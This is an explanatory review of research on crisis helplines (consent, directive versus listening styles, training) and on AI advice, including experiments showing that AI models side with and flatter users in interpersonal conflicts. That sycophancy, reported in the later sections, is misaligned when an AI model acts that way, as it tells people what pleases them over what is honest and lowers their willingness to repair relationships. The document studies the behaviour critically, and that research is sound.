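Most callers at imminent risk agree to some action. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied eight centres in the network that later became 988. There, 132 counsellors filled in a questionnaire after each of the 491 calls in 2012 on which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk of suicide. On 76.4% of these calls, they got the caller's agreement to at least one action, most often something the caller would do, such as work on a safety plan. They sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. They rarely sent mobile crisis teams, and did so without consent on only five calls.

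Agreement was harder to get once an attempt had begun. On the 99 calls where one had, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement 47.5% of the time and with it 30.3%.

Volunteers acted without the caller's agreement on 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. They got agreement on 59.2%, compared with 80.9%. The most likely explanation is practice. Volunteers answered calls for an average of 6.6 hours a week and paid staff for 28.5, and counsellors who worked longer hours were less likely to act without consent. But hours and volunteer status were so closely correlated that Gould and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. They also acknowledge that experienced counsellors may sometimes become too comfortable with risk. If practice is the explanation, a volunteer on a weekly shift particularly needs a supervisor to consult before sending help.

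Counsellors also acted without consent less often when the caller engaged with them (18.2% of calls) than when the caller engaged little (53.7%). This fits 988's rule of engaging the caller first. However, the callers in the most danger may also be the hardest to talk to, and the counsellors themselves rated callers' engagement.

Nobody could check whether the counsellors had judged the danger correctly. Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon's warning that the word "imminence" casts "a spell of certitude where none exists", because suicide risk can change from minute to minute. Some callers whom counsellors overruled would presumably have survived without an ambulance, and some callers for whom they didn't send one may have died.

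### What happens to callers afterwards

Gould's team later interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their call. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), they report that 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. This is encouraging for 988 as a whole, but counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the interviews are not evidence about people whom 988 had overruled.

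Many studies of crisis lines leave out the callers in most danger. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias, partly for this reason. Researchers can follow such callers, though. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* describes a Chinese hotline that followed up 2,000 high-risk callers in that age group for a year. The hotline reached 1,656 of them at least once, and 278 of these, or 16.8%, had carried out a suicidal act. The callers it couldn't reach were more likely to have reported high intent when they first rang, so the true share may be higher. Getting a caller safely through one night therefore isn't enough, whether or not she agreed to an ambulance.

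### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to send emergency services to a random half of callers who refuse help, but no researcher could ethically run it. Hoffberg and colleagues recount that researchers monitoring American calls in 2003 and 2004 twice started a rescue themselves because the helper hadn't.

A more realistic study would compare similar callers at centres that often overrule people and centres that rarely do, then check hospital and death records over the following year. Large studies of this kind are possible, but only if the line knows who its callers are. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports a randomised trial with 102,709 users of the Veterans Crisis Line, in which supportive letters made no difference to suicide attempts but were followed by more use of mental health care. Drapeau also found that 988 centres record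 imminent risk and dispatches inconsistently, so researchers would first have to make sure the centres' records were comparable.

Researchers could also randomly assign some centres to explain their policy at the start of a call, and see whether callers then say more or less about suicide. Where mobile teams exist, researchers could compare outcomes for people who met a team and people who met the police, including whether they would ring again. Neither study would include people who never rang because they feared the police, so researchers would have to find them through surveys of the general population.

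If overruled callers died as often as similar callers whose wishes other centres had respected, 988 would have little reason to keep its third step. If overruled callers died much less often and were just as willing to ring again, Trans Lifeline's refusal would be harder to defend, at least where a mobile team could go instead of the police. Neither result would persuade someone who believes, as Befrienders Worldwide's principle of self-determination implies, that an adult who understands what she is doing may refuse to be saved.

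## Do callers in crisis do better when the helper challenges or directs them?

In studies of thousands of crisis calls and many more chats and texts, callers generally did better when the helper was warm and then worked with them on the problem. Listening alone looks less effective, at least in the later studies. But hardly any of this research covers challenge in the sense of telling a caller that she is wrong, because the researchers mostly counted questions, advice and sympathy. The trial with problem drinkers suggested that people resist when a counsellor confronts them, but those drinkers had come for a checkup, so the finding may not apply to callers in crisis.

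### Listening in on calls

The first careful comparison grew out of an argument at Montreal's suicide prevention centre about whether to teach volunteers a particular method. Mishara and Daigle (1997), in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*, studied 617 calls from 263 suicidal people to that centre and a smaller one in Sherbrooke. Observers listened in without the 110 volunteers being able to tell. Because the ethics committees had forbidden recording, the observers sorted everything the volunteers said into 20 categories during the calls, classifying 66,953 responses in all. On an average call, 34% of the responses expressed acceptance, 26% were questions to establish the facts, and 15% gave information, suggestions or advice.

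Neither centre taught a style, so volunteers used their own. Mishara and Daigle used a statistical procedure to sort the calls by similarity, which produced two groups. In the 391 calls they labelled Rogerian, volunteers expressed more acceptance and approval, and more often left a sentence unfinished for the caller to complete. In the other 226, which they labelled directive, volunteers asked more factual questions and gave more advice. They also reflected back more of what callers said, which is surprising because reflection is usually a listening technique.

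Observers rated how depressed the caller sounded at the start and end of the call, and volunteers rated how urgent the risk of suicide was. Volunteers also tried to get the caller to agree not to attempt suicide and to take some further step, such as contacting the centre again.

| Result | Rogerian calls | Directive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Caller sounded less depressed by the end | 16% | 10% |
| Volunteer's rating of urgency fell | 28% | 25% |
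| Caller made an agreement | 72% | 61% |
| Caller made an agreement and kept it | 57% | 49% |
| Caller hung up early | 11% | 20% |

The difference in urgency could easily be due to chance, but the differences in mood, agreements and hang-ups probably aren't. With either style, most callers sounded no less depressed at the end of the call. About a quarter of the callers had been ringing frequently for a long time. Among them, a more Rogerian style was linked to better mood but not to lower urgency or more agreements, whereas among other callers it was linked to all three. Mishara and Daigle suggest that one conversation can't do much about a problem that has lasted for years.

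The hang-ups make the comparison less convincing. Volunteers at both centres had to assess the risk at the start of a call. If a caller hangs up after three minutes, the volunteer may have done little except ask questions, so the call will look directive and also count as a failure. Mishara and Daigle found much the same two groups when they excluded calls of a minute or less, but calls of three or four minutes could still bias the comparison. The same observer usually coded the volunteer's words and rated the caller's mood, and may have heard more improvement in callers whose volunteers sounded kind.

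The study also included no purely non-directive calls. Even the most Rogerian volunteers asked direct questions about suicide and proposed an agreement. The study therefore suggests that fairly directive calls go better with plenty of acceptance, but it doesn't show that a service like Samaritans is right to avoid direction altogether. Mishara and Daigle warned against using a Rogerian style alone, and pointed out that suicide prevention centres usually teach volunteers to give orders to a caller in immediate danger.

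Mishara's team later monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American helplines and analysed the outcomes of 1,431 crisis calls. This time active listening had no significant relationship with how callers fared. Callers did better when the helper was empathetic, respectful and supportive, made good contact with them, and worked with them to solve problems. According to the *Summary of Research and Evaluation of Crisis Helplines* (2013), from the Australian crisis line Lifeline's research foundation, supportive helpers validated feelings, gave moral support, reframed the situation, talked about their own experiences and offered to call back. Active listening did make callers more likely to cry, but crying didn't reliably lead to better outcomes.

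Empathy helped and active listening didn't, perhaps because a volunteer can restate and reflect competently while the caller feels that nobody much cares. This is what some Samaritans callers meant by "robotic". The list of supportive behaviours includes talking about oneself, which Samaritans volunteers aren't supposed to do. It also includes reframing, which is a mild challenge because the helper offers the caller a different way to see the situation. The researchers combined these behaviours into one score, so we can't tell whether reframing helped callers or merely came from helpers who were good at everything else.

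Observers also judged that the best calls blended directive and non-directive help in a way that suited the call. This is sensible but not very informative, since an observer who has just heard a call go well will probably think the blend suited it.

About one caller in ten ended the call more apprehensive, sad, hopeless or confused. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, 15.6% of the calls fell below minimum standards, and on four of them the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Any comparison that included helpers this hostile would make empathy and respect look effective, so part of the study's finding may be that contempt is harmful, which few people doubted.

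Direct questions, though, don't seem to have hurt callers. Hoffberg and colleagues also describe a 2014 study in which monitors listened to 241 calls at ten centres in California. Counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts on 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres, and callers to the network centres were more likely to become less distressed. The two sets of centres probably differed in other ways, such as funding and training, so the questions may not explain why more of the network's callers improved.

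### The order of listening and problem-solving

A single label for a whole call doesn't show the order of events. A volunteer who listens for ten minutes and then helps to make a plan gets the same label as one who starts with a plan and switches to listening when the caller objects. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, therefore coded 269 online chats turn by turn. Each chat lasted at least half an hour and was with an adult who had mentioned being suicidal and was using the crisis centre, in British Columbia, for the first time.

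Coders used Clara Hill's list of helping behaviours to label everything the counsellors wrote, then sorted the labels into active listening (restating, reflecting feelings and reassuring) and collaborative problem-solving (closed questions, information and direct guidance). Cox and colleagues also counted an open question as problem-solving if it proposed a solution, so that category included the kind of disguised advice that Butler and colleagues had noticed on Kids Helpline.

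They classed 202 chats as resolved, usually because the person had clearly become less distressed or less suicidal. In the other 67, which they classed as unresolved, the person was no better, turned down a referral, said the chat hadn't helped, or left while the counsellor was protesting.

Overall, the two groups of chats were very similar. Problem-solving made up 37% of what counsellors wrote in the resolved chats and 33% in the unresolved ones. The difference is statistically significant, but a supervisor reading one transcript from each group probably wouldn't notice it.

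Cox and colleagues put more weight on how the mix of listening and problem-solving changed during a chat. Resolved and unresolved chats both began with roughly 85% listening. In resolved chats, the share of problem-solving at first rose by about two percentage points per turn. It rose more slowly through the middle, then sped up, reaching 91% by the end of the longest chats. In unresolved chats, it rose more slowly from the start, levelled off at about 60%, then fell to 54% as counsellors returned to listening.

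However, problem-solving in the unresolved chats levelled off only at about the sixtieth turn, and the average chat had 31 turns, so few chats can have lasted long enough to show counsellors returning to listening. The curve fitted to the unresolved chats also has a single bend, which means it has to come down eventually once it has flattened out. At the thirtieth turn, close to where an ordinary chat ended, the published curves put problem-solving at roughly 54% in resolved chats and 49% in unresolved ones. Counsellors in resolved chats did therefore move towards problem-solving a little faster.

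Cox and colleagues suggest that counsellors in the unresolved chats had started on solutions too soon, sensed that the relationship was strained, and went back to listening to repair it. That fits the theory behind staged helping, but these counsellors had moved towards solutions more slowly than the others, so at most they moved too fast for the people they were talking to. It seems at least as likely that the person seeking help set the pace. Somebody who still feels desperate will keep returning to the pain until they are calm enough to talk about what comes next, and a decent counsellor will follow their lead. Cox and colleagues agree that clients must influence both the conversation and its outcome. Their definition of success makes cause and effect still harder to separate, because a person who refuses a referral cuts short the problem-solving and, by that definition, leaves the chat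 unresolved.

Studies of other services also put solutions late in the conversation. *Relationship of Telephone Crisis Intervention Process to Successful Crisis Resolution*, a small 1989 study by Echterling and Hartsough, looked mostly at callers who weren't suicidal. It found that calls were more successful when three of four kinds of helper behaviour changed systematically as the call went on. Helpers on successful calls spent the first third finding out what had caused the crisis. In the second third they continued with this but also helped callers to understand and express their feelings, and in the last third they turned to solutions. This order differs slightly from the one Cox and colleagues describe, because it begins with fact-finding, and they would have counted many fact-finding questions as problem-solving. But neither study supports opening with a plan.

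In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) analysed 80,885 conversations between 408 counsellors and people who had contacted a text line. Afterwards the line asked each texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" About 19% answered. Of the 113 counsellors with enough answers to judge, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Between 66% and 86% of each of the most successful counsellors' texters said they felt better, compared with 42% to 59% for the least successful.

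This design partly solves the problem in the chat study, because one easy texter can't make a counsellor look good over many conversations. Counsellors chose texters from a queue, but both groups took the next in line about 60% of the time and dealt with similar problems. The successful counsellors identified the main problem sooner and started working on it with the texter sooner. They also checked that they had understood, and used fewer stock phrases. Apparently they listened efficiently, which left more time for the problem.

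Texters were more likely to write about the future and about other people after the counsellor had done so, and those who changed perspective tended to feel better. This resembles the second step on the scale of challenge, where the helper asks Ruth what it was like for Nina when their parents rang. But Althoff and colleagues measured perspective by counting words. If a counsellor wrote that Nina had been cruel, Ruth might also write about other people without considering Nina's side.

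A counsellor can evidently start on solutions too early or too late. In *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) tried to measure this in conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service. They compared the range of replies a phrase usually gets with the range of messages it follows. When a counsellor asks whether the texter has confided in anyone, the reply is usually about a sister or a friend, so the question moves the conversation forward. "Sounds frustrating" can get almost any reply, but it nearly always follows a description of something frustrating, so it responds to what the texter has already said.

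They found that this measure tracked a conversation's progress and gave some indication of how well it went, though they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They warn that a counsellor who hurries forward may never make an empathetic connection, while one who only looks back may leave the texter ruminating, or going over the same troubles repeatedly, which can make people feel worse. A strict listener has to take the second risk seriously, since Ruth could easily spend half an hour describing how Nina insulted her.

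### Training and practice

In all of these studies, counsellors may have responded differently to callers who were already improving. Madelyn Gould's team avoided this problem by running a randomised trial of a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) in the American network that later became 988. They randomly assigned 17 centres to receive the training at three different times, so that centres still waiting could serve as a comparison. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls between June 2008 and December 2009.

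Hoffberg and colleagues consider this the most robust evidence on what happens during crisis calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high with an ASIST-trained counsellor. If half of callers seemed less suicidal after talking to a counsellor without the training, about 64% would after talking to one with it. Callers with trained counsellors also had higher odds of feeling less overwhelmed (1.46 times as high), more hopeful (1.35) and less depressed (1.31).

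According to SPRC's *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), the trained counsellors kept callers on the phone longer and talked more about callers' reasons for living, their mixed feelings about dying, and the friends or relatives who could support them. They were no more likely than other counsellors to show empathy, build rapport or let callers talk about their feelings, and they didn't assess suicide risk more thoroughly. The improvement therefore seems to have come from something they did besides showing empathy.

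Asking a suicidal caller about her reasons for living is probably the closest thing to a challenge in these studies. The counsellor sets the caller's wish to live beside her wish to die, much as Hill's students learned to set two contradictory statements side by side. The counsellor doesn't have to contradict her, because part of the caller already disagrees with the plan. This approach would be harder to use with Ruth if she had no doubts about who should apologise.

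The trial shows that the course helped, but not which part of it helped. Gould's team assigned training to centres at random, but counsellors still decided which questions to ask and which callers to ask. Callers who could think of reasons for living may have been in less danger to begin with, and longer calls may have helped regardless of what was said.

Motivational interviewing also addresses people's mixed feelings, but it has been less successful on a suicide prevention chat line. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* compared counsellors trained in the method with counsellors who carried on as usual, and the trained counsellors' chats went no better. The counsellors weren't assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than the ASIST trial. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a method that helps drinkers over several sessions will also help a suicidal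 stranger in a single chat.

Practice may matter as well as training. Hoffberg and colleagues describe another study by Mishara's team, of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, in which helpers with more than 140 hours of experience on calls got better results. A volunteer answering calls for four hours a week would reach that in about eight months. Paid and volunteer helpers did about equally well.

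The experienced helpers' main advantage was that they made fewer callers worse. Suicidal urgency rose during 5.4% of their calls, compared with 12.2% of calls to less experienced helpers. The difference in how often it fell was much smaller, at 16.8% of calls to experienced helpers and 14.7% of calls to the others. Callers to experienced helpers were also more likely to keep the agreement they had made (50.1% compared with 31.1%), although the researchers could follow up only a small minority of callers.

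The more experienced helpers may have done better because they had learned what not to say, or because people who find the work distressing or are bad at it tend to leave before they reach 140 hours. Mishara and Daigle looked for a link between experience and outcomes in their earlier study and found none worth reporting, though their volunteers averaged only 109 hours. To separate learning from dropping out, researchers would have to follow the same helpers over time. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) uses records that make this possible, from more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations between 2015 and 2020. Nearly a quarter of the counsellors had more than 125 conversations each, which took them about six months on average. Their training included a lot of guidance on how to handle a conversation but no explicit guidance on how to get better at it.

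### What callers say weeks later

A caller who feels calmer at the end of a call may not stay that way. In 2020 and 2021, Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, but 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since.

Gould and colleagues asked callers how far the counsellor had done each of a dozen things, and grouped the answers into three scores: connection, such as making the caller feel heard and less alone; collaborative problem-solving, such as treating her as a partner and leaving her feeling empowered; and safety, such as finding reasons for living and ways to stay safe. Callers who gave higher scores on any of these were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot and had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, and were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since.

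The link with later suicidal thoughts is the most interesting because it connects callers' ratings to something other than their opinion of the call. But someone who has had a bad fortnight may look back on the call less warmly. The three scores also tended to rise and fall together, so the study can't show whether callers need both connection and problem-solving or whether good counsellors happen to provide both. Callers rated connection nearly 14 out of 15 on average, which makes it hard to compare warm counsellors with cold ones.

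Plans are prominent in 988's rules, but their effect was limited. Callers who had made a plan for a future crisis were more likely to say that the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves (73%, against 57% of those who hadn't). But neither that plan, a plan for staying safe after the call, nor a referral to mental health services made a significant difference to whether suicidal thoughts came back. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* also warns that the standard method of making a safety plan doesn't meet every caller's needs, and that how easy it is to use depends partly on the caller's circumstances. A counsellor who insists on completing the plan may be putting the form ahead of what the caller needs.

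How a caller feels at the end of the call has some value as a measure. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), researchers assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and reached 380 of them again within three weeks. How much a caller still wanted to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of whether she was suicidal later. A helper who notices that a caller still strongly wants to die therefore has good reason to keep the call going, even if the caller thanks her warmly.

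### Directing someone and disagreeing with them

Hoffberg and colleagues judged the evidence for crisis lines as a whole to be weak. Only two of their 33 studies were randomised trials, and about half measured nothing after the conversation ended. The only study they rated at low risk of bias compared suicides among older people in Hong Kong who had and hadn't used a helpline, so it doesn't show how helpers should talk to callers. Later research has been encouraging but hasn't fixed these weaknesses. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls, but the researchers measured distress in very different ways.

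Surveys also miss people who give up on a conversation. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) therefore treats a Crisis Text Line conversation as a failure if the texter stops replying and the counsellor has to close it alone. The researchers matched 500 of these with 500 conversations of similar length that texters had rated as helpful. This measure is useful for studying challenge because a texter who feels accused may well leave without filling in a survey. But some texters may have stopped replying because they fell asleep or had to put the phone away.

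A more basic problem in deciding whether to challenge people is that researchers have counted a good deal of directing and very little disagreement. A counsellor who tells a frightened caller to ring her brother is directing her, but the caller may be relieved that someone has taken charge. If the counsellor says "I don't think your brother hates you", he is disagreeing with her without telling her to do anything. Cox and colleagues classed every remark as either listening or problem-solving, so any disagreement would have been counted as one or the other. Mishara and Daigle did have a category called rejection, which was more common in directive calls, but they didn't test its effect separately.

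These studies therefore give some support for listening first and then working on the problem, and less for only listening. They don't show whether a columnist should disagree with Ruth. Disagreement may have been rare on these calls anyway, because helping someone who is thinking about suicide get through the night is usually more urgent than telling her she was unfair to her sister.

The outcomes measured also suit suicidal callers better than they suit Ruth. If a desperate caller feels calmer and no longer wants to die, the helper has achieved most of what anyone could ask of one call. Ruth would probably feel better if a volunteer told her that Nina had behaved disgracefully. She would say so when asked, and the conversation would count as a success even if she then sent a message that kept Nina away for another year.

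Crisis Text Line could allow a fairer test. According to *Adapting from Downturns*, the service assigns texters to counsellors at random, so people with easier problems can't choose the gentler counsellors. Researchers could compare counsellors who often question a texter's account of a quarrel with those who seldom do. They would have to ask texters how they felt when the conversation ended and, some weeks later, what had happened with the other person.

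## Do people prefer the advice that serves them?

Helpers disagree about how far a help-seeker's satisfaction shows that the help was good. Samaritans treat callers as the experts on their own lives, so a caller's opinion of the call ought to count for a lot. A columnist who tells Ruth to be the first to apologise expects her to be annoyed, and wouldn't conclude from her annoyance that the advice was bad. Counsellors who listen first and challenge later would rather ask Ruth again in a month how satisfied she is. A 988 counsellor who has sent an ambulance to someone who refused it can hardly judge the decision by that person's rating of the call.

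This matters because people may not usually prefer the advice that does them most good. Experiments with AI advisers suggest that people in a quarrel often prefer a reply that takes their side.

### Three experiments on taking sides

The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how sycophancy affects people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. An AI system is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or endorses its user more than it should. Some participants got replies that endorsed what they had done, and the others got replies that disapproved of it.

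Two of the experiments used short descriptions of four quarrels, adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, had taken the writer's side. Participants weren't told the result of the vote. They imagined being the writer, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other person. They also rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. If Ruth's letter had been one of the four, some participants would have read that her parents had a right to know, and others that she had broken a promise.

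In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI in a live eight-turn chat. Participants first saw four common kinds of conflict and recalled a similar one they had experienced, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts so that people could plausibly change their minds and wouldn't become too upset. The endorsing AI took users' side about as often as leading commercial systems did.

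| Effect of endorsing replies, compared with disapproving ones | Vignettes, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | Vignettes, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7 | up 2.04 points (62%) | up 1.53 points (43%) | up 1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends, on the same scale | down 1.45 points (28%) | down 1.03 points (21%) | down 0.49 points (10%) |

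The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had a firm view of a quarrel they had lived through. Even so, a whole point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one conversation. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who got a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an endorsing one.

Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the endorsing adviser more and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage. They don't seem to have noticed that the adviser was taking their side. According to Stanford University (2026), they described both kinds of AI as objective equally often, possibly because the endorsing replies rarely told people they were "right" and used neutral, academic-sounding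 language instead.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply they read, although an AI had written every reply. People rated the supposedly human replies higher and trusted them more, but the label made no significant difference to how far a reply changed their judgement. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference either. Endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. A helpline volunteer who tells Ruth that Nina behaved disgracefully could therefore do much the same damage as a chatbot, especially if Ruth thinks volunteers are impartial.

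An exploratory analysis suggests why endorsement has this effect. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Such a reply would give Ruth better arguments for what she did but no new thoughts about Nina.

### Endorsement or disapproval?

The experiments had no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because endorsement made people more stubborn or because disapproval made them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval. This should worry strict listeners. The Samaritans volunteer's email to Ruth repeated her reasons without agreeing or disagreeing, and Ruth could easily have taken it as support.

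Two of the same researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, later helped test a neutral adviser. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an additional experiment in which 1,099 people had one conversation with either an agreeing AI or a neutral one. The agreeing AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Blaming the other person isn't the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict the Science paper. But it suggests that the disapproving replies in the Science paper may account for a good part of the effect found there.

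The research on crisis lines hardly touched on disagreement, but Cheng and colleagues had an adviser tell hundreds of people that they had behaved badly. These people were more willing to apologise than those who were told they were right, which may be good news for columnists. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much the criticism helped, but the criticism evidently didn't backfire as badly as the theory of resistance might suggest.

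The researchers measured what people intended to do, but didn't check whether anyone in the live chats went on to apologise. A person can finish a conversation meaning to ring her sister and then not do it. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users' misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Mikel Galar, who thought the evidence was solid but wanted to see the findings replicated with more varied people and settings.

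It is also unclear whether everyone should have become readier to apologise. Reddit voters had at least agreed that the writers of the vignettes were wrong, but nobody knew who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, and some participants may have had little to be sorry for. The woman who asked Ellie Tesher whether her infidelity justified her boyfriend's death threats already blamed herself far too readily. An adviser who made her more conciliatory would have scored well on this measure while putting her in danger.

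### How often AI took the user's side

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often AI systems endorse people without being told to. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, three sets of questions and counted the replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do.

Professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments endorsed the person 39% of the time on 3,027 general requests for advice. The models' rate was 48% higher. The models also took the writer's side 51% of the time on 2,000 posts where Reddit voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

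The much-quoted figure that AI endorses people 49% more often than humans do seems to be a difference in percentage points. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, because the researchers had picked posts on which the voters condemned the writer, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the general requests, a typical model took an explicit position in only about 900 of its replies. The rest gave no clear verdict, and may or may not have sounded like approval.

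Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to Science, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng wrote that popular comments and expert replies may not resemble ordinary conversation, and that humans are also likely to flatter each other. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the reply by Cheng and colleagues, explains that they deliberately chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They got similar results with judgements from paid online workers. They said it is an open question whether a friend would have agreed more or less often than these strangers.

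The choice is reasonable for comparing AI with columnists and volunteers, who are also strangers. The models are now outdated, so their exact rates are a poor guide to today's systems, but the habit of siding with the user has persisted. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the more recent GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of two-choice questions. With no special instructions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time. An adviser who ignored that view would match it about 50% of the time.

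### Readers compare chatbots with columnists

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 50 questions, five from each of ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Dear Prudence and Ask a Manager. In June 2023 they put the questions to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. About 400 people recruited online each read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, without knowing who had written which. They tended to find ChatGPT's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

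ChatGPT's answers were twice as long as the columnists', so the researchers repeated the survey with another 400 people and answers of equal length, and got the same result. Participants couldn't tell which answer came from ChatGPT, but 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer their own question.

Howe and colleagues chose advice columns because they wanted to compare ChatGPT with humans who were trying to be empathetic. But some columnists have said that their first job is to entertain. A brisk answer that regular readers of Dear Prudence enjoy may seem rude to someone who has never read the column and sees a kinder answer beside it.

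Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who tries to work out what is right in his New York Times column, The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language, which may explain part of its lead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such studies because The Ethicist's questions are so difficult.

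The gap seems to narrow when the AI matches the columnist's style. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model and then gave it 20 of his dilemmas. When people rated single pieces of advice, they found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among members of the public, at 60%. The figures were 51% for business students and 55.5% for academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, but either of these results could be due to chance.

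Meincke and colleagues also showed that people's wish for a human adviser is less firm than Howe's surveys suggest. Of those who had read only the dilemma, 73% wanted a human expert to answer it. Of those who read both answers, 53% preferred the human's when the authors were named and 46% when the names were hidden.

For *When AI Gives Advice* (December 2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues asked 161 people who give advice at work, including teachers, coaches, counsellors and personnel staff, to judge replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post came with its top-voted comment, another popular comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters ranked both AI answers above both comments, and by a wider margin when asked to imagine the person following the advice for several months and to say which reply would do the most good.

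Asking raters about long-term benefit is an improvement on asking which reply is better. In a follow-up, 49 raters compared replies that an AI had polished. They ranked a polished human comment first overall, but a polished GPT-4o answer first for long-term benefit. So raters may distinguish between the reply they like best and the one they think would help most. They were still guessing about the benefit, though, and self-discipline is an easier subject than Ruth's. Someone who can't get out of bed on time may leave out important facts, but their problem doesn't involve a sister whose side of the story is missing.

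### What an onlooker can judge

Onlookers can tell whether a reply is clear, considerate and relevant to the question. They also have an advantage over the person who asked, because the reply doesn't flatter them. A stranger gains nothing from reading that Ruth was right to tell her parents, so if he prefers that answer, he presumably thinks it is a good one.

The vignettes in the Science paper suggest how much this distance matters. Reddit voters read the original posts and decided that the writers were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues then asked other people to imagine being those writers, and these participants gave higher marks to the replies that said they had done nothing wrong. The comparison is rough because the voters and the participants were different people. But someone in a real quarrel would probably find endorsement even harder to resist than someone imagining one.

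An onlooker can't tell whether the advice would work, because he doesn't know what Ruth left out of her letter and won't be there when Nina reads the message. He has to go by how the reply sounds, and fluent writing can make weak advice sound wise. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier experiment in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier also warns that an answer can seem compelling without being sound. Maier's team found that AI models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people do, a pattern no one could notice from a single cautious answer.

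Ratings like those that Howe, Dillion and Kumar collected are therefore good evidence that AI can write advice that strangers respect. They also make it hard to argue that only a human can sound understanding. But they are not evidence that people would have been better off following ChatGPT's advice than Dear Abby's, because nobody in these studies acted on the advice.

### Whose approval the helper needs

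A newspaper columnist needs the approval of other readers much more than the letter writer's. If Ruth hates the reply and stops reading the paper, the columnist has lost one reader. Thousands of others may have enjoyed it, and most of them have no reason to take Ruth's side against Nina. This makes it easier for a columnist to tell a letter writer that she is wrong.

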